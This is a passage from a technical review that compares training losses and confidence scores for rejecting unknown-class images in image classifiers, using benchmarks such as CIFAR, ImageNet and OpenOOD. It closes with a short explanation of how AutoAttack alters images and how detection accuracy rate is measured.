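When the top logit is far above the others, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) gives very different images scores just below 1. This compression alone doesn't harm rejection, but changing the scale of the logits can also change how the images rank, because the closest rival class counts for more when the logits are large.

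Suppose a known picture shows a cat that looks a little like a dog, and an unknown picture looks faintly like a cat but like nothing else. The table gives invented logits for both, first at a small scale and then multiplied by 20.

| Picture | Largest logit (MLS) | Second logit | Other eight logits | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, small logits | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.161 |
| Unknown, small logits | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.142 |
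| Known, large logits | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0.982 |
| Unknown, large logits | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.997 |

The MLS ranks the known picture higher at both scales, but the MSP ranks it higher only when the logits are small. A network can meet a margin of 4 instead of 0.2 by making all its logits 20 times as large, which would not change the MLS ranking. Real training doesn't rescale the logits so neatly, partly because weight decay penalizes large weights, but the example shows why the MSP is more fragile than the MLS. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the MSP would undo a pure change of scale without retraining.

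Trained networks also overshoot the margin, as Spratling and Schütt's confidence histograms show. HEM doesn't penalize a lead that is larger than necessary, and an update made for one picture can widen the leads of others. For CIFAR-10, the margin rule gives 0.2, so a picture can fully satisfy the HEM loss with an MSP of only 0.12. The margin therefore sets a minimum for the leads on training pictures, and an operator can't work out a rejection threshold from it.

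### LogitNorm with four scores

The main LogitNorm experiment used the MSP, but Wei and colleagues also tested three other scores on the same six sets of unknown pictures. ODIN divides the logits by 1,000 before the softmax and slightly alters each picture to raise its confidence. The division makes the logits tiny, so apart from the alteration, ODIN ranks pictures by how far the largest logit exceeds the average. GradNorm uses the size of gradients computed for the test picture. The table gives average FPR95, where lower is better.

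| Score | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.52% | 15.65% | 79.82% | 58.35% |
| ODIN | 40.32% | 12.95% | 70.71% | 58.13% |
| Energy score | 26.82% | 19.14% | 70.87% | 65.46% |
| GradNorm | 58.98% | 17.78% | 87.01% | 61.89% |

LogitNorm improved results with every score on both datasets, but by very different amounts. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell by 41 points with GradNorm and by less than 8 with the energy score. The energy score was the best of the four for cross-entropy and the worst for LogitNorm. If each loss uses its best score, LogitNorm's advantage on CIFAR-10 is about 14 points.

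The energy result also depends on the temperature T in the energy score, T log Σ exp(zⱼ/T). Wei and colleagues set T to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100 for the LogitNorm networks.

Temperature matters for LogitNorm because its logit vectors are short. Suppose two pictures have ten-class logit vectors of lengths 1.48 and 0.49, the averages for CIFAR-10 pictures and house numbers, and each vector has one large logit and nine smaller, equal ones. At T = 1, their energy scores are 2.47 and 2.32. Adding 0.2 to every logit of the second picture would raise its score to 2.52 and reverse the order, although its softmax output would stay the same. A low temperature makes the energy score nearly equal to the largest logit. At T = 0.1, the scores are 1.40 and 0.47, so the same shift would not reverse the order.

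*T2FNorm* reports the opposite result for the energy score. LogitNorm training lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 91.1% to 85.0%, whereas Wei and colleagues found a rise from 93.07% to 96.09% with the same network design, WRN-40-2. The test sets differ, since *T2FNorm* averages over nine sets that include unknown objects from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. But *T2FNorm* also describes the energy score as parameter-free, which suggests that the temperature T stayed at its default of 1. If so, the temperature probably explains much of the disagreement.

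### Feature collapse

Ding and colleagues examined the networks' features to find out why LogitNorm's results are uneven. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how much the features of the training images varied in each direction of feature space. With LogitNorm, a few directions accounted for most of the variation, and several had close to none. They call this dimensional collapse.

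They also describe an "origin collapse", in which the features of unknown pictures cluster near zero. To see it directly, they trained a network with only two features and plotted those features for CIFAR-10 pictures and pictures of house numbers. Origin collapse also occurs under cross-entropy, but they argue that LogitNorm encourages it.

The two kinds of collapse should affect scores differently. Features near zero help the MSP because they usually give unknown pictures short logit vectors. The nearest-neighbour score scales every feature vector to length one, which removes this difference in length. It then depends only on the directions of the features, and dimensional collapse leaves fewer directions in which an unknown picture can differ from known ones.

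To connect LogitNorm with the origin, Ding and colleagues give a bound on the length of the logit vector z in terms of the feature vector h:

σ_min‖h‖ − ‖b‖ ≤ ‖z‖ ≤ σ_max‖h‖ + ‖b‖

Here b is the last layer's bias vector, and σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of its weight matrix. In their networks, ‖b‖ was about 2% to 4% of σ_max, so they conclude that dividing by the length of the logit vector is nearly the same as dividing by the length of the feature vector.

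The lower half of the bound can't hold for every feature vector. ResNet-18 has 512 features and a CIFAR-10 classifier has 10 logits, so features can change along at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. The bound needs the extra assumption that the features lie in the directions the last layer uses. The measurements did show a roughly proportional relationship, so the conclusion may still be sound in practice.

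### ELogitNorm

The remedy that Ding and colleagues presented at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, replaces the length of the logit vector with a distance to the decision boundaries. The boundary between two classes is the set of features for which their logits are equal. If m is the predicted class and wᵢ is the last layer's weight vector for class i, the distance from a picture's features to the boundary between m and i is

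dᵢ = |z_m − zᵢ| / ‖w_m − wᵢ‖

ELogitNorm averages this distance over the k − 1 other classes and divides the logits by the result:

D = (1/(k − 1)) Σ dᵢ

L = −log [ exp(z_y / D) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / D) ]

For the cat photograph with logits 5, 3, 0 and −1, the gaps to the top logit are 2, 5 and 6. If every pair of weight vectors is 10 apart, the distances are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and their mean, D, is 0.433. Dividing the logits by D gives scaled logits of 11.5, 6.9, 0 and −2.3, so "cat" has a probability of 0.99 and the loss is 0.01.

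The example also shows why the loss has no temperature to tune. When all the weight vectors are a distance ω apart, D equals the average gap divided by ω. Dividing the logits by D therefore makes the average gap ω, whatever it was before. This spacing, which the network learns during training, takes the place of 1/τ in LogitNorm. With ten classes, a spacing of 6.8 gives the top class a probability of 0.99 if the other nine logits are equal.

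Ding and colleagues also found that features varied more evenly across directions with ELogitNorm than with LogitNorm. This is better evidence that ELogitNorm prevents collapse than their geometric argument, which starts from the fact that D is zero wherever all the logits are equal. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this imposes 9 conditions on 512 features and leaves a 503-dimensional space, which they contrast with the single point where the feature length is zero. However, LogitNorm divides by the length of the logits, not of the features, and that length is zero wherever all ten logits are zero, which normally leaves 502 dimensions. The count therefore hardly distinguishes the two losses.

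ELogitNorm was tested on OpenOOD with several scores, including the nearest-neighbour score and SCALE, which rescales an image's features before computing a score. The table gives AUROC for ResNet-18 networks trained with cross-entropy, followed by AUROC for those trained with ELogitNorm.

| Training set and score | Near-OOD, cross-entropy | Near-OOD, ELogitNorm | Far-OOD, cross-entropy | Far-OOD, ELogitNorm |
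|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 88.03% | 92.89% | 90.73% | 96.68% |
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbour | 90.64% | 92.56% | 92.96% | 96.60% |
| CIFAR-10, SCALE | 82.62% | 92.36% | 86.46% | 96.94% |
| CIFAR-100, MSP | 80.27% | 79.68% | 77.76% | 84.51% |
| CIFAR-100, nearest neighbour | 80.18% | 80.12% | 82.40% | 82.84% |
| CIFAR-100, SCALE | 80.99% | 78.86% | 81.42% | 84.92% |
| ImageNet-200, MSP | 83.34% | 83.06% | 90.13% | 93.58% |
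| ImageNet-200, nearest neighbour | 81.57% | 82.73% | 93.16% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet-200, SCALE | 84.84% | 80.84% | 93.98% | 95.21% |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of score hardly matters for a network trained with ELogitNorm. The three scores differ by less than 1 point, compared with as much as 8 points for a network trained with cross-entropy. SCALE gains the most from ELogitNorm because it works so badly with cross-entropy. ELogitNorm also beat CIDER and NPOS, two training methods designed for the nearest-neighbour score, on both kinds of unknown picture.

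Results on the larger datasets are more mixed. ELogitNorm improved every far-OOD result in the table, though by less than half a point with the nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-100. But with the SCALE score, near-OOD AUROC fell by 2 points on CIFAR-100 and by 4 on ImageNet-200. These drops contradict the paper's supplement, which says that ELogitNorm consistently improves every score on both near-OOD and far-OOD pictures.

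LogitNorm accounts for much of ELogitNorm's gain over cross-entropy. With the MSP on CIFAR-10, LogitNorm reached an AUROC of 92.33% for near-OOD and 96.74% for far-OOD, practically the same as ELogitNorm. ELogitNorm helps more on CIFAR-100, where it raised far-OOD AUROC from LogitNorm's 81.53% to 84.51%. It also helps more with scores that work poorly with LogitNorm, such as ReAct, which caps unusually large features.

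Calibration also depends on how the loss is paired with the scaling of the logits. On CIFAR-10, dividing the logits by D lowered the expected calibration error from 26.7% to 1.8% for ELogitNorm but raised it from 3.3% to 23.3% for cross-entropy.

### Normalising the features instead

T2FNorm normalises one step earlier than LogitNorm. During training, it divides the feature vector by its length and by a temperature of 0.1, then passes the result to the last layer. It does the same when predicting a class, but skips the division by length when computing the confidence score. Keeping that division when computing the score raised average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 19.7% to 48.66%.

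T2FNorm also makes feature lengths differ more between known and unknown pictures than LogitNorm does. In a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, known pictures had features 1.13 times as long as those of unknown pictures under cross-entropy, 2.83 times under LogitNorm and 6.01 times under T2FNorm. The researchers also suspect that LogitNorm makes the last layer's weights small and nearly uniform, so that irrelevant features contribute to the logits.

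*T2FNorm* compares the three losses using the MSP, the energy score and DICE, which uses only the most important weights in the last layer. The table gives AUROC averaged over three network designs.

| Training set and score | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 90.9% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10, energy score | 92.0% | 86.7% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DICE | 89.1% | 92.5% | 95.6% |
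| CIFAR-100, MSP | 77.1% | 82.0% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-100, energy score | 80.1% | 77.5% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100, DICE | 79.6% | 76.9% | 83.5% |

T2FNorm is only slightly better than LogitNorm with the MSP. Its main advantage is that it works about equally well with all three scores. The gap between the two methods on the energy score may be smaller than it looks, since a lower energy temperature would probably have helped LogitNorm.

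### Splitting the largest logit

Instead of looking for a loss that suits every score, Zhang and Xiang divided the MLS into two scores and trained a network for each. They start from a cosine classifier, whose weight vectors all have the same length. Apart from a constant, each logit is then

zᵢ = ‖h‖ cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between the features h and the weight vector of class i. The largest cosine shows how closely the features point towards a class, and the length ‖h‖ shows how strong they are. The MLS multiplies the two, so a weak result on one can spoil a good result on the other. Decoupling MaxLogit adds them instead, with an adjustable weight.

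Different losses suit the two parts. Besides cross-entropy and focal loss, the researchers tested cross-entropy combined with center loss, which pulls each picture's features towards the average for its class. The table gives average AUROC on the six sets of unknown pictures for cosine classifiers trained on CIFAR-100.

| Score | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Center loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cosine | 84.14% | 90.90% | 77.40% |
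| Feature length | 76.39% | 69.85% | 89.85% |
| MLS | 82.53% | 83.41% | 89.62% |
| Weighted sum of cosine and length | 85.34% | 89.38% | 89.86% |

Of the three losses, focal loss is the best when confidence is scored by the cosine and the worst when it is scored by the length. The reverse is true of center loss, so a researcher who tested only one of these scores would recommend the wrong loss for the other.

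The full method, DML+, takes the cosine from the focal network and the length from the center-loss network. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-100 is about 91.6%, less than 1 point above the focal network's cosine alone, although it requires running two networks. On CIFAR-10, its average over eight sets, including near-OOD images, is 97.09%. Averaging the logits of two ordinary networks gave 91.63% with MLS, compared with about 89% for either alone, so the second network explains only part of the improvement.

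### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison of losses should test every loss with every score, because the best loss can change with the score. For near-OOD pictures on ImageNet-200, cross-entropy and ELogitNorm are practically tied with the MSP. Cross-entropy leads by 4 points with SCALE, while ELogitNorm leads by about 1 point with the nearest-neighbour score. All three comparisons use the same trained networks. Testing every combination adds little computation, because most scores need no retraining.

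Researchers should choose one score for each loss, using unknown pictures that they keep out of the final test. Otherwise, a loss tested with more scores has more chances to look good by luck. They should use the same score for near-OOD and far-OOD pictures, since an operator can't switch scores depending on which kind arrives.

The validation pictures need to resemble the unknown pictures that matter. Wei and colleagues chose LogitNorm's temperature using random noise, and Zhang and Xiang used noise to set the weight between cosine and length. Tuning on noise reveals nothing about the test sets, but a setting that works for noise may not be the best one for an unfamiliar animal. *T2FNorm* instead tuned its scores for CIFAR-10 networks on part of CIFAR-100, which was also one of its nine test sets. Even if the individual pictures were different, the scores were tuned on one of the kinds of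 pictures used in the test. OpenOOD's separate validation set of unknown pictures largely avoids both problems.

Each pair of loss and score also needs equal tuning. A low energy temperature suits LogitNorm's short logits, so testing LogitNorm at T = 1 disadvantages it, but lowering T only for LogitNorm could disadvantage cross-entropy. The loss's settings need equal tuning too. Spratling and Schütt's margin rule comes from tests of accuracy, which hardly depends on the margin, so a researcher who plans to use the MSP should choose HEM's margin by how well the MSP rejects validation images.

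## Which loss is best at rejecting unknown classes?

No loss is best at rejecting unknown classes in every test. LogitNorm and HEM usually beat cross-entropy when the confidence score is the MSP and most of the unknown images look very different from the training classes. When the unknown classes resemble the known ones, LogitNorm has a clear advantage on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet-1K. Triplet loss and average precision loss do slightly better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 but mostly worse on datasets with more classes.

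### Fifteen comparisons between HEM and cross-entropy

Spratling and Schütt tested HEM on five datasets, with three network designds for each. The smallest network has about 20,000 weights and the largest, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, has about 87 million. Within each of the 15 combinations, they normally used the same training settings for every loss. They usually trained each network five times from different random starting weights, but trained two of the ImageNet-1K networks three times and the largest only once.

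| Training set | Networks | Unknown pictures from existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet, a small convolutional network, a fully connected network | Omniglot and KMNIST (handwritten characters), FashionMNIST (clothing) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, small MobileNet, WRN-22-10 | Textures, house numbers, CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Large MobileNet, ResNet-18, PreActResNet-18 | Textures, house numbers, CIFAR-10 |
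| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18, Inception, WRN-28-10 | Textures, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50, Swin-T, ViT-B/16 | Textures, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O |

They also tested every network on four sets of 10,000 synthetic pictures:

- random blobs
- noise, with a random value for every pixel
- known test pictures with their pixels shuffled
- known test pictures with randomised phase, which keeps the original mix of coarse and fine detail but scrambles the shapes

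They calculated AUROC separately for each of the seven sets and then took the average.

With the MSP as the score, HEM had a higher average AUROC than cross-entropy in 14 of the 15 combinations. If the two losses were equally good and the combinations were independent, the chance of HEM winning at least 14 times would be about 1 in 2,000. The combinations share test sets and training recipes, so they aren't fully independent, but the result still clearly favours HEM. The paper plots most of its results instead of listing them, but it does give a figure for WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10, where HEM reached 96.16%, or 96.56% with half the initial learning rate.

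Averaged over all 15 combinations, HEM came first and LogitNorm was close behind. In the revised paper, *HEM*, Spratling and Schütt (2025) again describe the two losses as similar at this task, although they also rank HEM above every other loss they tested.

Reducing overconfidence can't be enough to make a loss better at rejecting unknown classes, because the plain MM loss reduced it without beating cross-entropy. Spratling and Schütt attribute the advantage of HEM and LogitNorm to less severe overconfidence, and their confidence histograms for WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10 partly support this. Cross-entropy gave most pictures a very high MSP, while LogitNorm, MM and HEM spread the known pictures over a much wider range.

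Spratling and Schütt explain MM's result by saying that it stops learning too early. This fits Vaze and colleagues' finding that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. MM also had a margin of 1 on every dataset, whereas HEM's ranged from 0.2 on CIFAR-10 down to 0.04 on ImageNet-1K. A margin of 1 gave MM its best rejection in preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, but another value might have suited the larger datasets better.

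HEM still rejected unknown pictures better than cross-entropy, and about as well as LogitNorm, when some classes had far fewer training pictures than others. Spratling and Schütt tested this by removing pictures from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until the largest class had 10 or 100 times as many as the smallest. HEM+, the variant with a separate margin for each class, also did better than logit-adjusted loss, a form of cross-entropy designed for classes of unequal size. Logit-adjusted loss adds the logarithm of each class's share of the training set to that class's logit during training.

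### What an average over seven test sets can miss

The four synthetic sets carry 57% of the weight in the average AUROC, so a loss that gained 5 points on each of them and lost 3 points on each of the other three would still raise the average by 1.6 points. Synthetic images are a reasonable test of how a classifier handles a faulty camera, but a poor test of how it handles an unfamiliar animal.

For the CIFAR-10 networks, only one of the seven sets, CIFAR-100, is near-OOD, so HEM's average of 96.16% is compatible with very different results on near-OOD pictures. If its AUROC on CIFAR-100 were 88%, about what cross-entropy achieves on near-OOD pictures in OpenOOD, the other six sets would have to average 97.5%. If it were 80%, they would have to average 98.9%. Both averages are possible for pictures as unusual as noise and shuffled pixels.

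The 14 wins are therefore good evidence that HEM helps reject a mix of mostly far-OOD images, but much weaker evidence that it helps reject unknown objects that resemble the known classes.

### Three losses built on other principles

Genç and colleagues compared cross-entropy with three losses that organise the training differently. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, five times with each loss, and tested them on the OpenOOD sets. They excluded variants of cross-entropy, such as focal loss.

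Triplet loss trains the network to place pictures of the same class close together in feature space. Each training example consists of an "anchor" picture, a "positive" picture of the same class and a "negative" picture of another class. The loss is

L = max(0, D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + 1)

where D is the squared distance between two pictures' features and 1 is the margin. Suppose the squared distance from a cat to another cat is 0.5, and from the first cat to a dog is 1.2. The loss is then 0.3, and it falls to zero once the dog's squared distance reaches 1.5. The trained network has no logits. It gives a new picture the label of the nearest training picture and uses the distance to that picture to score confidence.

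The choice of negatives affects how much the network learns. Genç and colleagues picked them at random for CIFAR-10 and used "semi-hard" negatives for the other two datasets. Semi-hard negatives, like the dog in the example, are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin.

Prototype loss gives each class one point in feature space, called a prototype, and trains the network to place each picture near the prototype of its class. It multiplies the squared distances from a picture to the prototypes by a negative constant, converts the results to probabilities with a softmax and applies cross-entropy. It also adds a small penalty on the distance to the correct prototype. The constant in this study was −0.1, so with two classes, a picture at a squared distance of 10 from the cat prototype and 40 from the dog prototype would get a probability of 95% for "cat".

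To compute average precision (AP) loss, the training program sorts the pictures in a batch by their logit for each class in turn. The loss for a class is low if the pictures that belong to it come first. Suppose a batch contains three cats, which rank first, second and fourth by their cat logit. The share of cats among the pictures down to and including each cat is 1, 1 and 3/4, which averages 0.917, so the loss for this class is 0.083. Ranks change in jumps and have no useful slope, so the training program uses the ranking errors to update the weights. Training ranks known pictures only against other known pictures, so AP loss isn't necessarily well suited to rejection, even though AUROC also measures ranking.

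For cross-entropy and prototype loss, Genç and colleagues used separate validation pictures to choose between the MSP and the entropy of the softmax output, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes, which suggests an unknown picture. It is 0.41 for the cat photograph with logits 5, 3, 0 and −1, and would be 1.39 if all four classes were equally likely. They chose entropy for cross-entropy loss on all three datasets and also used it for AP loss. The table gives the average AUROC over the five runs.

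| Training set and unknown pictures | Cross-entropy | Triplet | Prototype | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.23% | 88.85% | 87.87% | 88.80% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.98% | 92.25% | 91.28% | 92.34% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.94% | 76.95% | 79.95% | 79.32% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 80.46% | 80.50% | 79.85% | 77.68% |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.54% | 74.44% | 80.78% | 82.47% |
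| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 91.16% | 84.70% | 89.73% | 90.54% |

On CIFAR-10, triplet and AP loss score about 0.6 points higher than cross-entropy on near-OOD images and 1.3 points higher on far-OOD images. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the far-OOD difference is more convincing. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy is best on near-OOD images and nearly tied with triplet loss on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-200, cross-entropy is best on both, and triplet loss scores 9 points lower on near-OOD images.

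On the two larger datasets, triplet loss also gives much lower accuracy on known classes than the other losses. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets are harder to form when there are many varied classes.

### Is the triplet loss better, or only its score?

The triplet network's small lead on CIFAR-10 could come from its nearest-neighbour score rather than its loss. Ding and colleagues list OpenOOD results for a ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy and scored by nearest neighbours. In the table, those results appear between two columns from Genç and colleagues.

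| Training set and unknown pictures | Cross-entropy, entropy score | Cross-entropy, nearest neighbour | Triplet loss, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.23% | 90.64% | 88.85% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.98% | 92.96% | 92.25% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.94% | 80.18% | 76.95% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 80.46% | 82.40% | 80.50% |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.54% | 81.57% | 74.44% |
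| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 91.16% | 93.16% | 84.70% |

With a nearest-neighbour score for both losses, cross-entropy beats triplet loss in all six rows. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy with this score also beats every combination of loss and score that Genç and colleagues tested. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks come from separate training runs and the two nearest-neighbour scores differ in detail. But it suggests that triplet loss has no real advantage in rejecting unknown classes, even on CIFAR-10.

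Genç and colleagues warn that their results describe pairs of losses and scores, not losses alone. They chose each score to suit the network's natural output, as a user would. The study is therefore a fair guide to which standard pair to use, but it is poor evidence of what the loss itself contributes.

### LogitNorm on near-OOD pictures

The original LogitNorm experiments included no unknown objects that resemble the training classes. OpenOOD includes them, and on CIFAR-10 LogitNorm still raises near-OOD AUROC by about 4 points with the MSP.

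On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD improvement disappears. Ding and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on the five OpenOOD sets, again using the MSP.

| Unknown pictures | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 72.09% | 67.50% | −4.59 |
| NINCO (near) | 79.95% | 81.73% | +1.78 |
| Near-OOD average | 76.02% | 74.62% | −1.40 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 88.41% | 94.57% | +6.16 |
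| Textures (far) | 82.43% | 89.30% | +6.87 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 84.86% | 90.75% | +5.89 |
| Far-OOD average | 85.23% | 91.54% | +6.31 |

LogitNorm improved AUROC by about 6 or 7 points on every far-OOD set. Of the two near-OOD sets, it improved AUROC on NINCO but reduced it by more on SSB-hard.

Extra training may account for some of the far-OOD improvement. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the LogitNorm network for 30 epochs, starting from an already trained ResNet-50. Their cross-entropy figure of 85.23% is the same as the one in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that they used the benchmark's published cross-entropy network without training it further.

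A better score would also have improved cross-entropy's results. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, switching a cross-entropy model from the MSP to the MLS gives about two thirds of LogitNorm's far-OOD improvement without retraining.

Compared with cross-entropy, ELogitNorm improves far-OOD AUROC with the MSP on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 but slightly lowers near-OOD AUROC. On ImageNet-1K it improves both, with near-OOD AUROC rising slightly to 76.88%.

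A plausible explanation is that LogitNorm works mainly by giving unfamiliar pictures short logit vectors. A photograph of an unknown dog breed has many of the same features as photographs of known breeds, so its logit vector may be almost as long as theirs. A photograph of a surface texture shares fewer features with the known classes, so it is easier to separate by length. This doesn't explain why LogitNorm does so well on near-OOD pictures for CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 has only ten quite distinct classes, so even its near-OOD pictures may resemble the training classes less than SSB-hard pictures resemble those of ImageNet-1K.

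Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 rejection methods and also found that none was best on every dataset. They found that data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, helps it reject images of unknown classes. The loss is therefore only one of several training choices that can improve rejection.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Spratling and Schütt think cross-entropy is worth replacing in almost all circumstances, while Genç and colleagues recommend cross-entropy as a strong default. These conclusions are compatible because cross-entropy is the only loss that both studies tested. HEM and LogitNorm can be better than cross-entropy even if triplet, prototype and AP loss are not.

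The test pictures also differ. OpenOOD contains no synthetic pictures and reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, whereas Spratling and Schütt combine everything in one average, which can hide weak near-OOD results. On ImageNet-1K, an average over all five sets would give LogitNorm a lead of 3.2 points, although it does worse than cross-entropy on near-OOD pictures overall.

The two groups also tuned the losses for different goals. Spratling and Schütt chose LogitNorm's temperature and MM's margin by how well the networks rejected unknown pictures, using the same seven sets used in the main CIFAR-10 tests. They justified HEM's margin mainly by accuracy, but they had also measured rejection on those seven sets for each margin. They kept cross-entropy's temperature at 1, so it had no setting to tune.

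Tuning probably gave LogitNorm and HEM a small advantage. Spratling and Schütt chose only one constant for each loss, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a combination they left out of the main tests. They then used the same LogitNorm temperature and the same rule for HEM's margin on all five datasets. But the same four kinds of synthetic image appear in every test, so a setting that works well on those images would help throughout.

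Genç and colleagues instead chose each loss's settings by accuracy on validation images of known classes, and used those of unknown classes only to choose the score. This avoids tuning on the test data, but the chosen settings could be poor for rejection. HEM's margin, for example, hardly affects accuracy but strongly affects rejection with the MSP. Prototype loss has two such settings, and different values might have improved its AUROC.

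The studies also differ in their training recipes. Genç and colleagues chose a learning rate for each loss separately, and the best values ranged from 0.0004 to 0.1. Spratling and Schütt used the same recipe for every loss. For CIFAR, they took it from a study of adversarial training with cross-entropy. They acknowledge that the recipe was probably not ideal for any of the losses, but expect that any bias would favour cross-entropy. Halving the learning rate improved HEM's AUROC by 0.4 points, which suggests that the recipe held HEM back slightly. They report this test only for HEM, so it doesn't show whether cross-entropy would have improved as much.

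### Does the loss still matter for a pretrained network?

Many users fine-tune an existing network instead of training a classifier from random weights. They take a large network already trained on a big collection of pictures and train it further on their own classes.

The effect of the loss on a pretrained network depends on how much of the network is retrained. Training only a new last layer leaves the features unchanged, so the loss can affect scores that use the logits but not scores computed from the features alone, such as the nearest-neighbour score. Retraining all the weights can change the features too, although a short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate leaves less room for change than training from scratch.

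The ImageNet-1K experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that the loss can still have an effect during fine-tuning. They used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the initial rate they used to train from scratch on the smaller datasets. Far-OOD AUROC was still about 6 points higher with LogitNorm than with the cross-entropy baseline, and 8 points higher with ELogitNorm. However, the starting network had probably already learned the same 1,000 classes, so the experiment doesn't directly test a network pretrained on a larger and more varied collection.

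Results for such networks show that the choice of network can matter a lot. Wizwand's *Near Out-of-Distribution Detection on CIFAR-100 (ID) vs CIFAR-10 (OOD)*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists five large networks from June 2021, with known pictures from CIFAR-100 and unknown ones from CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a picture's features are from the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features normally vary. The table gives AUROC.

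| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| BiT-M R50x1 | 81.15% | 81.71% |
| BiT-M R101x3 | 83.69% | 90.10% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.22% | 95.31% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.89% | 95.53% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 combined | 92.08% | 96.23% |

AUROC with the MSP differs by 11 points between the weakest and strongest networks. Switching to the Mahalanobis score raises it by up to 6 more points. Cross-entropy, prototype loss and AP loss differed by less than 2 points on near-OOD pictures when Genç and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. For near-OOD pictures, a better network and score may therefore help more than a better loss. The table doesn't compare losses, so it doesn't show whether LogitNorm or HEM would improve these networks further.

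Pretraining also means that an "unknown" class may not be new to the network. Cats, trucks and the other CIFAR-10 classes are common in large image collections, so a pretrained network has probably learned features for them before fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. SSB-hard has the same problem because, according to Zhang and colleagues, its categories come from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet that researchers often use for pretraining. A high AUROC on these sets may not carry over to objects that were also missing from the pretraining images.

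HEM's results don't settle the question either, because Spratling and Schütt trained their ViT-B/16 from random weights on ImageNet-1K. A direct test would fine-tune the same pretrained ViT-B/16 separately with cross-entropy, LogitNorm and HEM, then compare near-OOD rejection using both the MSP and the Mahalanobis score. If the losses differed only with the MSP, the loss would probably be changing the logits more than the features, and a user could get much the same benefit by choosing a different score.

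## Does changing the loss help to reject adversarial images?

Changing the loss helps slightly against one standard attack, but no published test shows that it would stop an attacker who knows the rejection rule. Networks trained with HEM handle more attacked pictures correctly than identical networks trained with cross-entropy do. On CIFAR-10, however, the HEM networks handle only about 6% of attacked pictures correctly, and a confidence score that did not separate attacked pictures from clean ones would reject about 5%. Unless stated otherwise, the networks in this section were trained only on ordinary pictures.

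### How AutoAttack alters a picture

A typical attack keeps the classifier's weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. The attack calculates how fast the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and then trims any change beyond the allowed limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats these steps many times.

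AutoAttack combines several attacks, so that a picture that resists one may still fall to another. Its main component, Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size. As Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, explain, it relies on two losses: cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which is

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

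For the cat photograph with logits 5, 3, 0 and −1, this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0), or −0.4. It becomes positive when a wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one, and it stays the same if all the logits double.

Untargeted versions of Auto-PGD push the image away from its correct class. Targeted versions push it towards a chosen wrong class, which is more effective but takes much more computation. AutoAttack also includes an attack that needs no gradients. It randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack.

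Spratling and Schütt used AutoAttack to alter 10,000 test pictures for each network under two limits. One limit applied to the largest change in any colour value, and the other to the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the limits were 8/255 and 0.5 for colour photographs, and 0.3 and 2 for MNIST digits.

### What the detection accuracy rate measures

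The detection accuracy rate (DAR) depends both on whether the system accepts a picture and on whether its label is right.

| | Label is right | Label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System accepts the picture | counts as correct | counts as an error |
| System rejects the picture | counts as an error | counts as correct |

DAR is the share of all test pictures in the two "correct" cells. Spratling adapted it from an error rate that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024. The threshold is set using only clean pictures, so that the system accepts 95% of those the network labels correctly. The same threshold applies to attacked pictures.

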